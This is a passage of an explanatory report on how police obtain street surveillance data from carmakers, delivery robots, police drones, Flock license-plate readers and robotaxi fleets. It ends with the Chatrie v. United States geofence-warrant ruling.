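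The authority also decided that the owners, not Tesla, were legally responsible for what their cars recorded, according to IAPP's *Netherlands' DPA investigation prompts changes to Tesla security cameras*. This is odd, since Tesla had chosen the settings that caused the trouble and only Tesla could change them for everyone. In Germany, a consumer federation sued Tesla for not telling buyers that filming people in public could break data protection law. Tesla then agreed to warn them, according to IAPP's *Tesla to warn of security camera risks in Germany* (2023). A warning helps careful owners obey the law, but when an owner ignores it, it protects pedestrians less than the Dutch changes do.

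### Which carmakers require a warrant for location data

Many newer cars also send their location to the manufacturer. In 2014 the American car industry promised to require a warrant or court order before giving such data to police, except in emergencies or with the customer's consent. Senators Wyden and Markey (2024) asked the companies what they actually did and reported the answers to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law:

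| Carmaker | What it required for location data |
|---|---|
| GM, Honda, Ford, Tesla, Stellantis | A search warrant |
| Hyundai | A search warrant or other court order |
| Volkswagen | A subpoena for six days of data or less, a warrant for more than seven |
| Toyota, Nissan, Subaru, BMW, Mazda, Mercedes-Benz, Kia | A subpoena |

The senators asked the commission to investigate Volkswagen and the seven companies in the last row for deceiving customers. Kelley Blue Book reported that a spokesman for the carmakers' association disputed the senators' account and said companies disclose location only in limited circumstances, such as with a warrant or court order or in an emergency. But the eight companies had confirmed to the senators' offices that they accepted subpoenas for location data.

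The protection of location data from police depends on how much data a carmaker stores as well as whether it requires a warrant. Honda required a warrant but kept location data for up to seven years. Mercedes-Benz accepted a subpoena but said it stored only the place where the car was last parked, so police would learn little from it. Toyota accepted subpoenas and kept data for up to ten years, and Hyundai kept data for up to 15 years. Tesla said it received location data only after a critical safety event such as a collision. Wyden and Markey think the best protection is not to collect the data at all.

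Tesla was also the only company that told customers about police demands. The senators mention one exception, a court's gag order. Tesla's guidelines list several more, including when it thinks telling the customer would be "futile".

Some carmakers have tightened their rules under this kind of scrutiny. Ford adopted its warrant requirement after talking to Senator Wyden's office. In July 2024, the office added Volvo to the companies that require a warrant, but reported no change at the eight that accepted subpoenas (Senator Wyden's office, 2024).

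The senators asked about location data, not video, but police could use location data to find video. In Oakland, officers had to walk around a crime scene looking for Teslas. A carmaker with years of stored locations might be able to tell them which of its cars had been parked there, including those that left before the police arrived. As more of those cars carry cameras that save video, detectives could also use such a list to identify owners to ask for footage.

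## Delivery robots and police drones

Delivery robots carry cameras that film people on the sidewalk from a few feet away. In 2023, robots from Serve Robotics and Coco were a daily sight in Los Angeles. The city's police now also fly camera drones. The public has more say over these drones than over the robots, which film the street in order to deliver food.

### The attempted theft of a Serve robot

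In February 2023, two men tried to steal a Serve robot in Hollywood. The robot got away, police arrested the men, and a court convicted them. 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD* traces what happened to the robot's video, using emails the site obtained from the police through a public records request.

In March, the Serve employee who had been remotely driving the robot emailed the video to an officer. Police later sent a subpoena, and in July Serve uploaded the footage with a letter stating what the robot had cost. 404 Media calls the March email proactive. Aduke Thelwell, Serve's head of communications, says police had asked for the video before the company deleted it. Either way, Serve seems to have handed over the video before any legal process required it.

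A shopkeeper would probably do the same after a break-in. But Waymo was also the victim in the Phoenix hit-and-runs, and officers there never got its video.

The emails show that Serve had been trying to build ties with the police since 2022. That August, a consultant for the company asked to meet officers in five neighborhoods, writing that Serve's bottom line would benefit if its expensive robots could operate "within safe corridors". An officer told colleagues to make sure two captains called that same day. In January 2023, Serve's head of public policy reported that a driver had repeatedly rammed a robot, said the company had video, and asked to discuss how to handle such cases. Coco had also asked police for a call about people who blocked its robots or tried to break into them.

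All of this concerns crimes against the companies. The police department said that robot companies supply video only when they have been the victim of a crime, according to Westside Today's *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted “Bot-Napping”* (2023), and none of the published emails contradicts that. This exception is fairly wide, though, because people often vandalize the robots. A company that wants police to protect its robots also has a reason to stay on good terms with them by granting other requests.

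Chris Gilliard, who studies surveillance, asked whether Serve would refuse a police request to watch a particular area. Serve's rules at the time didn't require it to refuse. The company had last updated its privacy policy in 2021 and had written it for customers, not for people on the sidewalk. The policy let Serve share information with police whenever the company thought this was necessary to protect itself, people who interact with it, or the public. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, promised not to use the robots for surveillance. Thelwell said that Serve routinely deleted camera footage and complied with subpoenas, but the company didn't say how long it kept the footage. Because a subpoena was enough, police could get Serve's video more easily than Waymo's, for which they typically got warrants.

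Serve's robots detect people mainly to avoid running into them. Security robots such as Knightscope's are built to detect people as possible intruders, and some also read license plates.

### How a drone answers a 911 call

In a drone-as-first-responder program, police send a drone to an emergency ahead of the officers. Chula Vista, a city south of San Diego, started the first one in the United States in 2018. UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista’s Drone Program*, a 2026 article from the San Diego Union-Tribune, describes most of the process:

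1. A drone pilot at police headquarters listens to the 911 call, and a marker on a map shows the caller's location.
2. The pilot can launch a drone before anyone has assigned the call to a patrol officer. The drone takes off from the roof and climbs to 200 or 300 feet. The department also has a newer model that can launch, navigate and return to its box by itself.
3. The drone sends live video to the computers and phones of the officers on their way.
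4. The department stores the video on Evidence.com, a private cloud service that also holds its body-camera recordings, according to the City of Chula Vista. CBS 8 reports that department policy sets a retention period of 90 days for video that shows no crime and two to five years for evidence. Police keep homicide footage permanently.

The footage a drone records on the way to a call matters most to bystanders. In a 2021 lawsuit over access to the videos, nobody disputed that the camera records from the moment police dispatch the drone. The department now says that pilots may not point the camera down until the drone is over the scene. That protects the yard directly below, but a camera aimed ahead can still film other yards at an angle. Los Angeles has a better rule, at least on paper. The LAPD's *Drone as First Responder* says that recording starts when the drone reaches the location or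 person of interest. The LAPD made its drone unit permanent in August 2026, after a 13-month pilot program.

Both departments say they don't use the drones for patrol. Baltimore's surveillance planes, by contrast, filmed much of the city whether or not anyone had called the police. Chula Vista's program is also small. Only about seven of its 46 drones are first-responder aircraft, and many of the rest are obsolete. Its police department reported 5,227 drone flights of all kinds for 2023 and 3,410 for 2024.

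In March 2021, the drones recorded about 92 hours of video. If the more than 1,200 Waymos in the San Francisco area were all on the road, they would together drive that many hours in less than five minutes. But a drone flies to reported trouble and can stay there, whereas a Waymo films a crime only if it happens to pass.

### What the response times measure

Police justify the drones mainly by their speed. Published figures for Chula Vista vary a great deal:

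| Calls | Drone | Officers on the ground | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority 1, the most serious | 3.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | Western City |
| Priority 2 | 6.2 minutes | 10.5 minutes | Western City |
| 911 calls | 4 to 5 minutes | 6 to 9 minutes | Axios |
| Calls where the drone arrived first | 97 seconds | Not given | City of Chula Vista |

Western City is a magazine for California's city officials, and the Axios figures come from *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025). The city's figure of 97 seconds, from May 2026, is so low partly because it leaves out every call on which officers arrived before the drone. The other rows are more informative, though they may not compare the same calls, because police choose which calls get a drone and the drone pilots don't work around the clock.

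A lead of two to four minutes can still matter. Acting police chief Dan Peak says a drone can show whether a reported weapon is real before officers arrive. That information could have helped officers in San Mateo before they approached two boys with a toy gun, although a drone's camera might not have recognized a painted-over toy either. The city also counts 4,629 calls on which the drone made it unnecessary to send patrol officers, which spared the callers and anyone they had called about an encounter with armed police.

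### Which neighborhoods the drones fly over

Chula Vista publishes a log of its police drone flights with maps and short explanations. A WIRED investigation, summarized by DroneXL (2024), used more than 22 million flight coordinates to work out where the drones go. Police sent drones more often to the poorer, largely immigrant west side than to the wealthier east. An average flight passed over 13 census blocks with about 4,700 residents.

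At that average, the 3,114 first-responder flights of 2024 would have passed over residents about 14.6 million times. In a city of roughly 275,000 people, a drone would have passed over each resident about once a week, and more often on the west side. Not every pass records someone, but many residents told WIRED that they felt watched.

The police attribute the difference to higher crime on the west side. They may well be right, since the drones respond to calls, and a map of patrol-car trips might look similar. Flights from the downtown headquarters also have to cross part of the west side to reach the east. Comparing drone flights per 911 call across neighborhoods would better test whether police favor one area for surveillance. Whatever the reason for the difference, people who live under the route are just as exposed to surveillance, even if they never called the police.

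By mid-2024, the program had made 20,000 flights and other departments were copying it, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). Outsiders could use the log to examine the program in detail, although WIRED found that about one flight in ten lacked a stated purpose. No one could do the same analysis for Waymo or Serve, because neither publishes its vehicles' routes.

### The lawsuit over drone video

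A flight log doesn't show what the camera recorded. In April 2021, Arturo Castañares, publisher of the newspaper La Prensa San Diego, asked for all of Chula Vista's drone video from the previous month, except any that was part of an ongoing investigation. California's public records law lets police withhold records of investigations. The city argued that this exemption covered every drone video, because any 911 call might turn out to involve a crime.

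The city also objected to the work of redacting the video. A police manager estimated that a technician needs an hour to redact three minutes of video, so the 92 hours would take 229 workdays. The trial court ruled for the city on both points.

In *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), the California Court of Appeal overturned that decision. Castañares had relied on an earlier case in which the state's highest court held that license-plate readers don't produce investigation records, because they scan every passing car. The appeals court distinguished drones because an officer sends each one to a particular call. But some calls, such as one about a water leak or a mountain lion, don't suggest a crime. The court therefore told the city to sort the videos by call. The city could withhold those that belonged to an investigation, whether or not police had opened a file. To withhold the others,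 it would have to show that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighed the interest in disclosure.

La Prensa San Diego's *CV Ordered to Pay $500K to LPSD Lawyers in Drone Case* gives the result from the winning side:

| How the city classified the videos | Videos | Ordered released |
|---|---|---|
| Part of an investigation file | 298 | 0 |
| Investigation without a file | 57 | 18 |
| Factual inquiry, no suspected crime | 7 | 7 |

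The newspaper had challenged 30 of the 57 videos in the middle row. The trial judge watched them and found that 18 were unrelated to any investigation. One shows a drone search for a burning car that wasn't there. The City of Chula Vista puts the total at about 24 videos and says the judge required it to blur faces and streets where necessary to protect privacy. The California Supreme Court refused to hear the city's appeal in August 2025, as McNabb (2025) reported in *California Supreme Court Declines to Review Drone Footage Disclosure Case*.

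The ruling opens only about 7% of that month's videos. It also shows why a court should check what police call an investigation, since the city was wrong about more than half of the labels the judge reviewed in that group. The city's estimate of the burden also looks inflated in hindsight. At its own rate, redacting 25 videos of average length would take about 16 workdays. A judge ordered the city to pay the newspaper's lawyer almost $500,000 in legal fees and costs, and the city had spent about $400,000 on the case by December 2023. Together, these sums come to about $36,000 for each of the 25 videos.

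Police departments may respond by labeling videos more carefully. LCW, a law firm that represents the California Police Chiefs Association, advises agencies to label any video that may involve law enforcement as such, even if it isn't attached to an investigation file.

The judges left open whether the public can see footage from a drone's flight to and from a crime scene, the part most likely to show people with no connection to the call. The footage would show whether pilots obey the camera rule, but releasing it unredacted would also give strangers video of people sunbathing in their yards, a danger the appeals court took seriously. Releasing the flight log poses less of that risk, but the log doesn't show where the camera was pointing.

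### Federal flight rules and the spread of police drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires drone operators to keep their aircraft in sight, which would prevent police from sending one across a city. In May 2019, it made Chula Vista's police the first in the country with permission to fly drones out of sight in an urban area. Other departments had to apply for waivers, and the FAA granted 976 for first-responder programs between 2018 and April 2025.

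It then sped up the process and issued more waivers in the next ten months than in the previous seven years, according to a Techdirt article by Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. More than 1,000 public safety agencies had received waivers by February 2026. The number of working police programs is certainly lower, because a waiver only permits a program and some of the agencies are fire departments. Axios counted 1,500 police and sheriff's departments that used drones in some form by late 2024, 150% more than in 2018.

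In August 2025, the FAA proposed general rules to replace the waivers. The rules would cover both package delivery and public safety, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), and so would make it easier for companies to fly camera-equipped fleets. Congress set a deadline of December 7, 2026 for the final version, but the White House's regulatory office was still reviewing the text on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). In January, the FAA had reopened public comment on two air safety questions, how crewed aircraft signal their positions and when they must give way to drones. States, cities and companies still mostly decide how long an operator keeps its video and who may watch it.

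### Council votes and company policies

California's AB 481 classifies drones as military equipment and requires a city council to adopt a use policy before police buy or use them. Police must then report each year on their inventory, how they used it and any complaints, and the council votes on whether they followed the policy. Chula Vista's council approved the latest report unanimously in April 2026.

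A council vote doesn't guarantee restraint. Stockton's council heard more than an hour of testimony, much of it about privacy and immigration enforcement, and then voted 7–0 for a $3.15 million drone program, according to The Next Web's *A California city just approved $3.15 million in police drones*. The supplier is Flock Safety, which also provides the city's license-plate readers. In *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state*, Ortiz (2026) described how residents elsewhere in the state have also objected to police drone programs.

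Chula Vista staff recommended switching to Flock's drone system to save $1.2 million a year, according to Ganjoo (2026) in *Flock and Chula Vista may expand their business relationship*. In September, police put the contract on hold, saying they wanted to give other vendors time to develop similar products. ABC 10News' *Chula Vista police put drone contract on hold* points to criticism of Flock's data sharing and to a new city ordinance that limits cooperation with federal immigration authorities. Whatever the reason, residents could see the supplier and the price, and object, before police acquired any Flock drones.

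People who walked past a Serve robot in 2023 had no comparable chance. The company could rewrite its own policy to change how long it kept their images or which police requests it accepted. Public records law covers a private fleet's material once a police department has it, which is how 404 Media got Serve's emails. But the law doesn't cover footage on the company's servers, and the police refused to release their incident reports.

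## License-plate readers: a camera network built for searching

Flock Safety, the company that supplies Stockton's police drones, built its business on license-plate readers. Police have to ask a robotaxi operator for footage, but officers whose department uses Flock can log in and search its records themselves, usually without a warrant. Courts have mostly allowed these searches so far, though *Chatrie v. United States* may change that. Plate readers are therefore the best available evidence of what police do with street images once a company makes them easy to search.

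### From a passing car to a search result

A plate reader photographs every car that passes it. Software finds the plate in the picture, converts its characters to text and stores them with the time and location. It also checks the plate against hot lists of vehicles police are looking for and can immediately alert an officer to a match, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2025). Stolen cars are typical entries, but the Brennan Center's *Automatic License Plate Readers* (2020) notes that hot lists can also include cars with unpaid parking tickets.

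The system keeps a record of each car it photographs, even though nearly all the plates are on no list. An officer can later look up every place where the cameras recorded a particular car, or every car they recorded at a particular place. The second kind of search amounts to a reverse request that no judge or company employee reviews. The records generally don't include the driver's name, but police can get it from other databases, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) explains in *Automated License Plate Readers*.

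Flock also logs each car's make, model, color and other details, so officers who don't know a car's plate can search by typing in a description. By contrast, a Chandler detective who wanted to find a black Jeep Patriot in Waymo's video in 2019 had to write a warrant and wait 15 days for the company to send a clip.

Police in Providence, Rhode Island, ran this kind of search after a gunman killed two people at Brown University in December 2025. They had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates, but no plate number. They searched 30 days of records from more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed 14 times since December 1, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*. The pictures showed the plate, and from it police learned that the car was a rental. They traced the gunman to a storage unit in New Hampshire less than a week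 after the shooting.

### Fixed cameras and repossession cars

Flock has cameras in more than 5,000 communities in 49 states, mostly at fixed points along roads. The company runs a nationwide database called "National Lookup", according to Stanley's (2026) article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*. Sharing records makes it harder for a city to control how long they exist, because its deletion schedule does not bind another agency that has already copied them.

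In August 2026, Flock cut its standard retention period from 30 days to seven, as Rankin and Lauer (2026) reported in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*. Customers can still choose a longer period, and their contracts may differ from the standard. According to Gioino, the Los Angeles Police Department's inspector general found that under the department's agreements, Flock could use data from the cameras however it liked and would store it for five years. The department has since drafted contract terms that would stop vendors from training AI on the city's data.

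Digital Recognition Network (DRN), a subsidiary of Motorola Solutions, puts its cameras on private cars instead. Many of the cars belong to repossession agents, who drive around looking for vehicles whose owners have fallen behind on their loans. In a brochure, DRN (2024) offers these agents access to 12 months of past sightings, and money for scanning other plates as they drive. Each car can carry up to four cameras. DRN's *License Plate Recognition (LPR) Cameras & Data* reports more than 500 million plate scans a month in over 300 US markets. That is about two a month per registered US vehicle, though agents surely scan some neighborhoods far more often than others.

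A repossession car resembles a robotaxi more than a camera on a pole does, because it drives through a city for a commercial purpose and photographs other people's cars. It also finds cars where their owners park them, often at home. The Brennan Center reports that businesses use plate data to check loan applicants' home addresses.

DRN supplies its records to lenders, but it has also resold access to a firm that serves private investigators, according to Vice. Police can search the same data through Vigilant, another Motorola business. By 2020, Vigilant had more than 5 billion scans, including 1.5 billion from police agencies. A 2024 Wired investigation, excerpted in Slashdot's *License Plate Readers Are Creating a US-Wide Database*, found that DRN's search results also included photos of political lawn signs outside people's homes and of people in T-shirts with slogans.

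### Flock's plans with Nexar and Ring

Flock once planned to scan plates from moving cars too. 404 Media's *Flock Pitched a Plan To Turn Uber and Lyft Drivers Into Roaming Surveillance Vehicles* describes a company presentation about using the dashcams of some 350,000 ride-hailing and delivery drivers. The dashcams would have come from Nexar, the company whose pictures Franchi and colleagues used to find food trucks in New York. The planned fleet was nearly 90 times the size of Waymo's in October 2026.

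Flock said it never carried out the partnership, according to 404 Media's reporting, excerpted on FlowingData. The presentation, which Flock wrote for the Georgia attorney general's office, is still good evidence that the company saw ordinary drivers as a possible source of plate data. It isn't clear whether Uber, Lyft or their drivers would have known about the scanning.

Flock and the doorbell-camera company Ring announced a partnership in October 2025. It would have connected Flock to Community Requests, a feature that police use to ask Ring customers for video. The companies canceled the partnership on February 12, 2026. Ring (2026) said that the integration needed more time and resources than expected, that it had never launched, and that no customer video had gone to Flock.

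The timing suggests that public criticism was another reason for the cancellation. Days earlier, Ring had run a Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that searches participating homes' footage for lost dogs, and many viewers worried that it could also search for people. The partnership itself had drawn weeks of criticism (Brown, *Amazon’s Ring cancels controversial partnership with tech company Flock amid privacy concerns*). The dog search had nothing to do with Flock, but the advertisement showed a large audience that software can search footage from many private cameras at once.

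### What officers have searched for

Flock's search records have exposed uses that many of its customers did not expect. In May 2025, a sheriff's deputy in Johnson County, Texas, searched the nationwide network for a woman he suspected of having had an abortion. According to 404 Media's *Flock Wants to Partner With Consumer Dashcam Company*, local police have also run searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, while Customs and Border Protection had direct access to Flock's system.

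California law forbids police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. About a dozen departments in Southern California shared it with immigration agencies anyway, according to KALW's *State legislature nixes bill that would have restricted sharing license plate data* (2026). Since June 2024, the state's attorney general has contacted 18 agencies about possible or known violations and sued the city of El Cajon, CalMatters reported in *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). An advocate at Oakland Privacy told CalMatters that police learned only afterward of a Flock pilot program that had let federal authorities search local records. Flock says it has ended its federal pilots.

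Other officers searched for people they knew. In Florida, police arrested an officer, Christopher Goodson, who had allegedly looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times in 21 months. A former Riverside County deputy who used Flock to stalk his former fiancée got six years in prison. In San Jose, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. The department fired him, but prosecutors did not charge him, partly because California's law on unauthorized database searches doesn't cover plate readers (Lartey, 2026, *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*).

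By September 2026, the Washington Post had documented more than 70 cases in which officers misused plate readers, many of them involving partners or former partners. The Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the technology, lists more than 150 cases, though its list also includes misread plates. The share of searches that are improper can't be calculated from either count, because both include only known cases and nobody has published a reliable total number of searches. The institute thinks its list is too short, since officers rarely have to give a specific reason for a search.

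An audit may have little information to check. In Riverside County, over 90% of the plates that deputies added to a hot list in July and August 2025 had a blank case field, according to LAist. By January 1, Flock will require officers to enter a case code before each search, and will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until their department has reviewed them. An officer can still enter the code of an unrelated case, but 700 searches for one car should stand out. Police in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after a voluntary version of the audit tool revealed improper searches.

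Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, calls the changes "window dressing" because officers will still decide whom to search for. In *Require Police to Get a Warrant to Search ALPR Data*, Schwartz and Cao (2026) argue that a judge should have to approve searches. A warrant requirement would have stopped an officer from casually checking on his wife, but it would also slow down urgent searches unless it included an emergency exception.

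### Wrong alerts and armed stops

A plate reader can also send police after the wrong car, because it misreads a plate or because the hot list is out of date. In a randomized trial in Vallejo, California, 37% of alerts from fixed readers and 35% of those from readers on police cars were misreads. A Los Angeles police audit released in July 2026 found that Flock cameras were wrong about one in three of the vehicles they identified as stolen.

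A third of alerts can be wrong even when the software misreads very few plates, because stolen cars are rare. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 passing cars are stolen and that the system catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags ten other cars, a third of its 30 alerts are false, even though it has flagged only about one innocent car in 10,000.

A false alert can be dangerous for the driver. A San Francisco officer's reader misread a woman's plate, and he radioed the wrong number along with a description of her car. A second officer stopped her without comparing the numbers, and police held her at gunpoint. In 2014 a federal appeals court allowed her lawsuit to go forward on whether the second officer should have checked the plate. Deputies also held Brian Hofer, who now leads the privacy group Secure Justice, at gunpoint after a reader wrongly flagged his car as stolen. An officer can catch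 most misreads by looking at the plate, but that won't show whether someone forgot to take a recovered car off the list of stolen cars.

### How much crime the readers solve

Most of the public evidence that plate readers solve crimes comes from individual cases. Piedmont Exedra's *‘Don’t Flock me’* (2026) lists suspected murderers, bank robbers and hit-and-run drivers whom the readers helped police catch in California within a year, along with dozens of recovered cars. The Brown University case is especially persuasive because each step is visible. Police had a description, and the cameras supplied the plate that led them to the gunman.

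Cases like these show that the readers sometimes help, but not how often police would have failed without them. Flock chooses which successes to publicize, and some look less clear later. In one case, its cameras helped police arrest a former North Carolina officer who had allegedly threatened a mass shooting at a festival in Louisiana, but a grand jury declined to charge him. Counting the solved cases that involved a plate search would not show how often the readers were needed either, because detectives may routinely run searches in cases they would have solved anyway.

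A better study would install readers in randomly chosen areas and compare how many crimes police solve there and elsewhere. The Vallejo trial was randomized, but the error rates above measure how accurate its alerts were, not how many crimes police solved. Researchers also rely partly on the seller for information. The Policing Project, a research group, acknowledges in *Automated License Plate Readers* (2024) that Flock supplied some of the information in its guide to regulating the technology.

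The evidence on how long police need the data is slightly better. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, says that when officers search without a full plate number, they do so within a week over 90% of the time. His figure comes from the company and counts searches rather than solved crimes, but it suggests that a short retention period would do little harm to routine investigations. Seven days of records would probably have been enough in Providence, where the Nissan had passed 14 times in about two weeks. Police object that older data has helped them with cold cases and missing people. Such cases may be a small share of searches but still include some of the most serious crimes.

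### Canceled contracts and new laws

Many cities have decided that the benefits don't justify keeping the cameras. The San Francisco Standard counted 82 Flock contracts that customers ended between August 2021 and May 2026, nearly half of them in the last five months of that period. Secure Justice counted more than 200 cities and agencies that ended plate-reader contracts in August 2026 alone. It is an advocacy group, and its count may include vendors other than Flock, but even half that number would be a sharp increase. Langley said in August that Flock was gaining customers ten times as fast as it was losing them. Stanley warns that cities that just switch vendors may end up with the same problems.

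California's legislature has tried and failed to tighten the state's rules every year since 2022. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in 2025, partly because it would have made police delete plate data after 60 days. The 2026 version, Senate Bill 1013, would have limited searches to criminal suspects and missing people, restricted sharing with national databases and let the attorney general conduct random audits. As a compromise, its supporters had already replaced deletion with archiving after 60 days, which would have preserved old records for cold cases but generally required police to get a warrant to search them.

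Nearly 40 police agencies and unions opposed the bill anyway, as did Secure Justice. Assembly Majority Leader Cecilia Aguiar-Curry pulled it on the last day of the session, before a floor vote.

Other states have acted. In *License Plate Reader Laws by State (2026)*, State of Surveillance (2026) reports that at least 28 states have a law on plate readers, and lists six that passed one in 2026: Washington, Oregon, Connecticut, New Mexico, Kentucky and New Jersey. Retention limits differ enormously:

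| State | How long users may keep ordinary plate data |
|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 3 minutes |
| Washington, Connecticut | 21 days |
| Missouri (executive order for police) | 30 days |
| Arkansas | 60 days for private businesses and landowners, 150 days for others |
| Kentucky | 90 days |

Most of these rules make exceptions for evidence. New Hampshire's 2007 limit lets police catch a stolen car as it passes but leaves them almost no history to search. Wyoming lawmakers considered a similar limit in the fall of 2026. Connecticut also bans the use of plate data for immigration enforcement. Alabama agencies, by contrast, keep the data for five years under state rules.

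In October, New York lawmakers passed a bill that requires consumer protection officials to regulate private plate readers but exempts police networks, according to Crow's Nest's *New York passes license plate reader bill* (2026). Such a law could affect companies like DRN, and perhaps a robotaxi operator that began to log plates.

### What a robotaxi operator would have to add

Waymo already has much of what such a network needs:

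| Part of the network | Plate-reader company | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras that record time and place | Yes | Yes |
| Software that finds plates in pictures | Yes | Presumably, since it blurs them |
| Software that converts plates to text | Yes | No public evidence |
| Records searchable by plate | Yes | No public evidence; staff can find footage by time and place |
| Hot lists with live alerts | Yes | No public evidence |
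| Direct searches by police | Yes | No; police have to request footage |

Waymo would still need software and a business decision to turn its cars into a searchable network of plate readers. The cars would have to read plates before Waymo blurred them, and each sighting would have to go into a central index that Waymo kept for weeks or months. Police would also need accounts to search the index, or Waymo could sell the data to a company that already has police customers, such as Flock or Vigilant.

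Even if each of Waymo's 4,000 cars read only 200 plates an hour for ten hours a day, the fleet would log 240 million sightings a month, almost half of DRN's total, in just 15 metropolitan areas. Unlike video, the data would be easy to transmit. At about 100 characters per sighting, one car's daily log would be roughly 200 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

An operator might want a plate index for itself, because drivers who hit Waymos often flee and a hot list would let the fleet look for their cars. Flock already offers companies shared hot lists, according to the ACLU of Maine, and a list of cars that had hit robotaxis would be an obvious addition.

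No robotaxi operator is publicly known to have built such an index or given police direct access to search its recordings. Flock's plan with Nexar came closest, but it involved human drivers and never went ahead. Waymo reportedly gave police one plate number after the fatal crash in Tempe, but that is very different from logging every car on the road.

The legal definition of a plate reader may be broader than the operators' own. Connecticut's 2026 act defines a plate-reader system as a fixed or mobile camera that, together with software, "can convert images of license plates or vehicle descriptors into computer-readable data" (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). A robotaxi's software already turns images of traffic into data about the vehicles around it, so a court might have to decide whether those data count as "vehicle descriptors" even if the car never reads a plate.

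## Chatrie v. United States and the constitutional limits on police access

State laws on plate readers differ widely, but the Fourth Amendment limits police in every state and generally requires them to get a warrant before conducting a search. Courts have not settled whether police conduct a search when they obtain street video from a fleet operator. The most important recent guidance is the Supreme Court's June 29, 2026, decision in *Chatrie v. United States*, which concerned phone location data.

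### The robbery and the three-step warrant

On May 20, 2019, a man with a gun robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000 and left on foot. Police learned from witnesses and security video that he had come from the corner of a church next door and seemed to be talking on a phone, but not who he was. In June, a magistrate signed a geofence warrant that ordered Google to reveal whose phones had been there.

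Google could do this because of Location History, a feature that more than 500 million people had switched on. It logged a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 meters. The warrant covered a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union and set out three steps:

| Step | What Google gave police | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positions inside the circle during the hour around the robbery, without names | 19 |
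| 2 | Positions inside and outside the circle over two hours, without names | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

Officers narrowed the list between steps without going back to the magistrate. One of the three remaining users was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and moved toward a residential area right after it.

Chatrie asked the court to exclude the data. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the data under the good-faith exception, which lets prosecutors use evidence that officers obtained by reasonably relying on a faulty warrant. On appeal, the full Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, split 7–7 on whether police had conducted a search. It upheld the trial judge's decision in one sentence.

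### The earlier law

Police conduct a search when they intrude on privacy that a person expects and that society accepts as reasonable. The third-party doctrine removes privacy protection from information people give to a company. It comes from *United States v. Miller* (1976), about a bank customer's checks and deposit slips, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about the phone numbers a man had dialed. The Supreme Court reasoned that customers take the risk that a company will pass such records on to the police.

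Drivers had little protection on public roads either. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), officers used a hidden beeper to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. The Court held that this was not a search because anyone could have seen the car, but it said different principles might apply to more sweeping surveillance.

GPS made more sweeping surveillance possible. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS device to a suspect's car and tracked it for four weeks. The Court ruled against them because attaching the device was a trespass. Five justices said in separate opinions that tracking a car for so long invaded the driver's privacy, even on public roads. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority applied that reasoning to phones. It held that police need a warrant for seven days of records showing which cell towers a phone connected to, even though a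 phone company holds the records. The Court left open whether police could get records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

### Why two hours of location data required a warrant

Six of the nine justices agreed that police had searched Chatrie's data. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them and relied mainly on *Carpenter*. Location History was far more precise than the cell-tower records in that case. It had about 720 readings a day instead of 101 and could show which floor of a building a phone was on. Police could also use it to look back at any place they chose, whether a crime scene, a protest or a private home. Users consulted it as a kind of diary, so they had more reason to consider it their own than they did a phone company's records.

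The government argued that two hours of data was too little to count as a search. Kagan answered that a single trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a by-the-hour motel. She also rejected an exemption for small amounts of data. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. If police can choose any two hours from a database of nearly everyone's movements, the short period does little to limit their power.

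Kagan also refused to apply the third-party doctrine. Google had repeatedly pressed users to turn on the feature without telling them how often it would record them or that police might get the data. More broadly, she wrote, people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed there was a search but would have relied on property law. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete his Location History, and Google's terms called it "your" information, so Gorsuch considered it one of the personal "effects" the Fourth Amendment protects. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with Kagan but would also have struck down the warrant's second and third steps because they let officers decide whose data to pursue. The officers first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only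 because Google insisted.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented. He compared Google to a travel agency that keeps a client's itinerary with the client's permission, and saw no reason to require a warrant for its records. He also asked why phone locations should get more protection than bank records, which can reveal just as much about a person's life. He thought the majority's rule had no principled limit and would soon spread beyond phones. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had disclosed to Google. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only Alito's objection to deciding the case at all.

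The majority sent the question of the warrant's validity back to the Fourth Circuit, which must consider whether each step had probable cause and was specific enough. Chatrie will probably gain nothing, since the good-faith exception will almost certainly apply, according to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). Police can't repeat the procedure with Google, because in 2025 the company moved Location History from its servers to users' devices. But other companies still store their users' locations, and Uber and Lyft are among those that have received geofence warrants.

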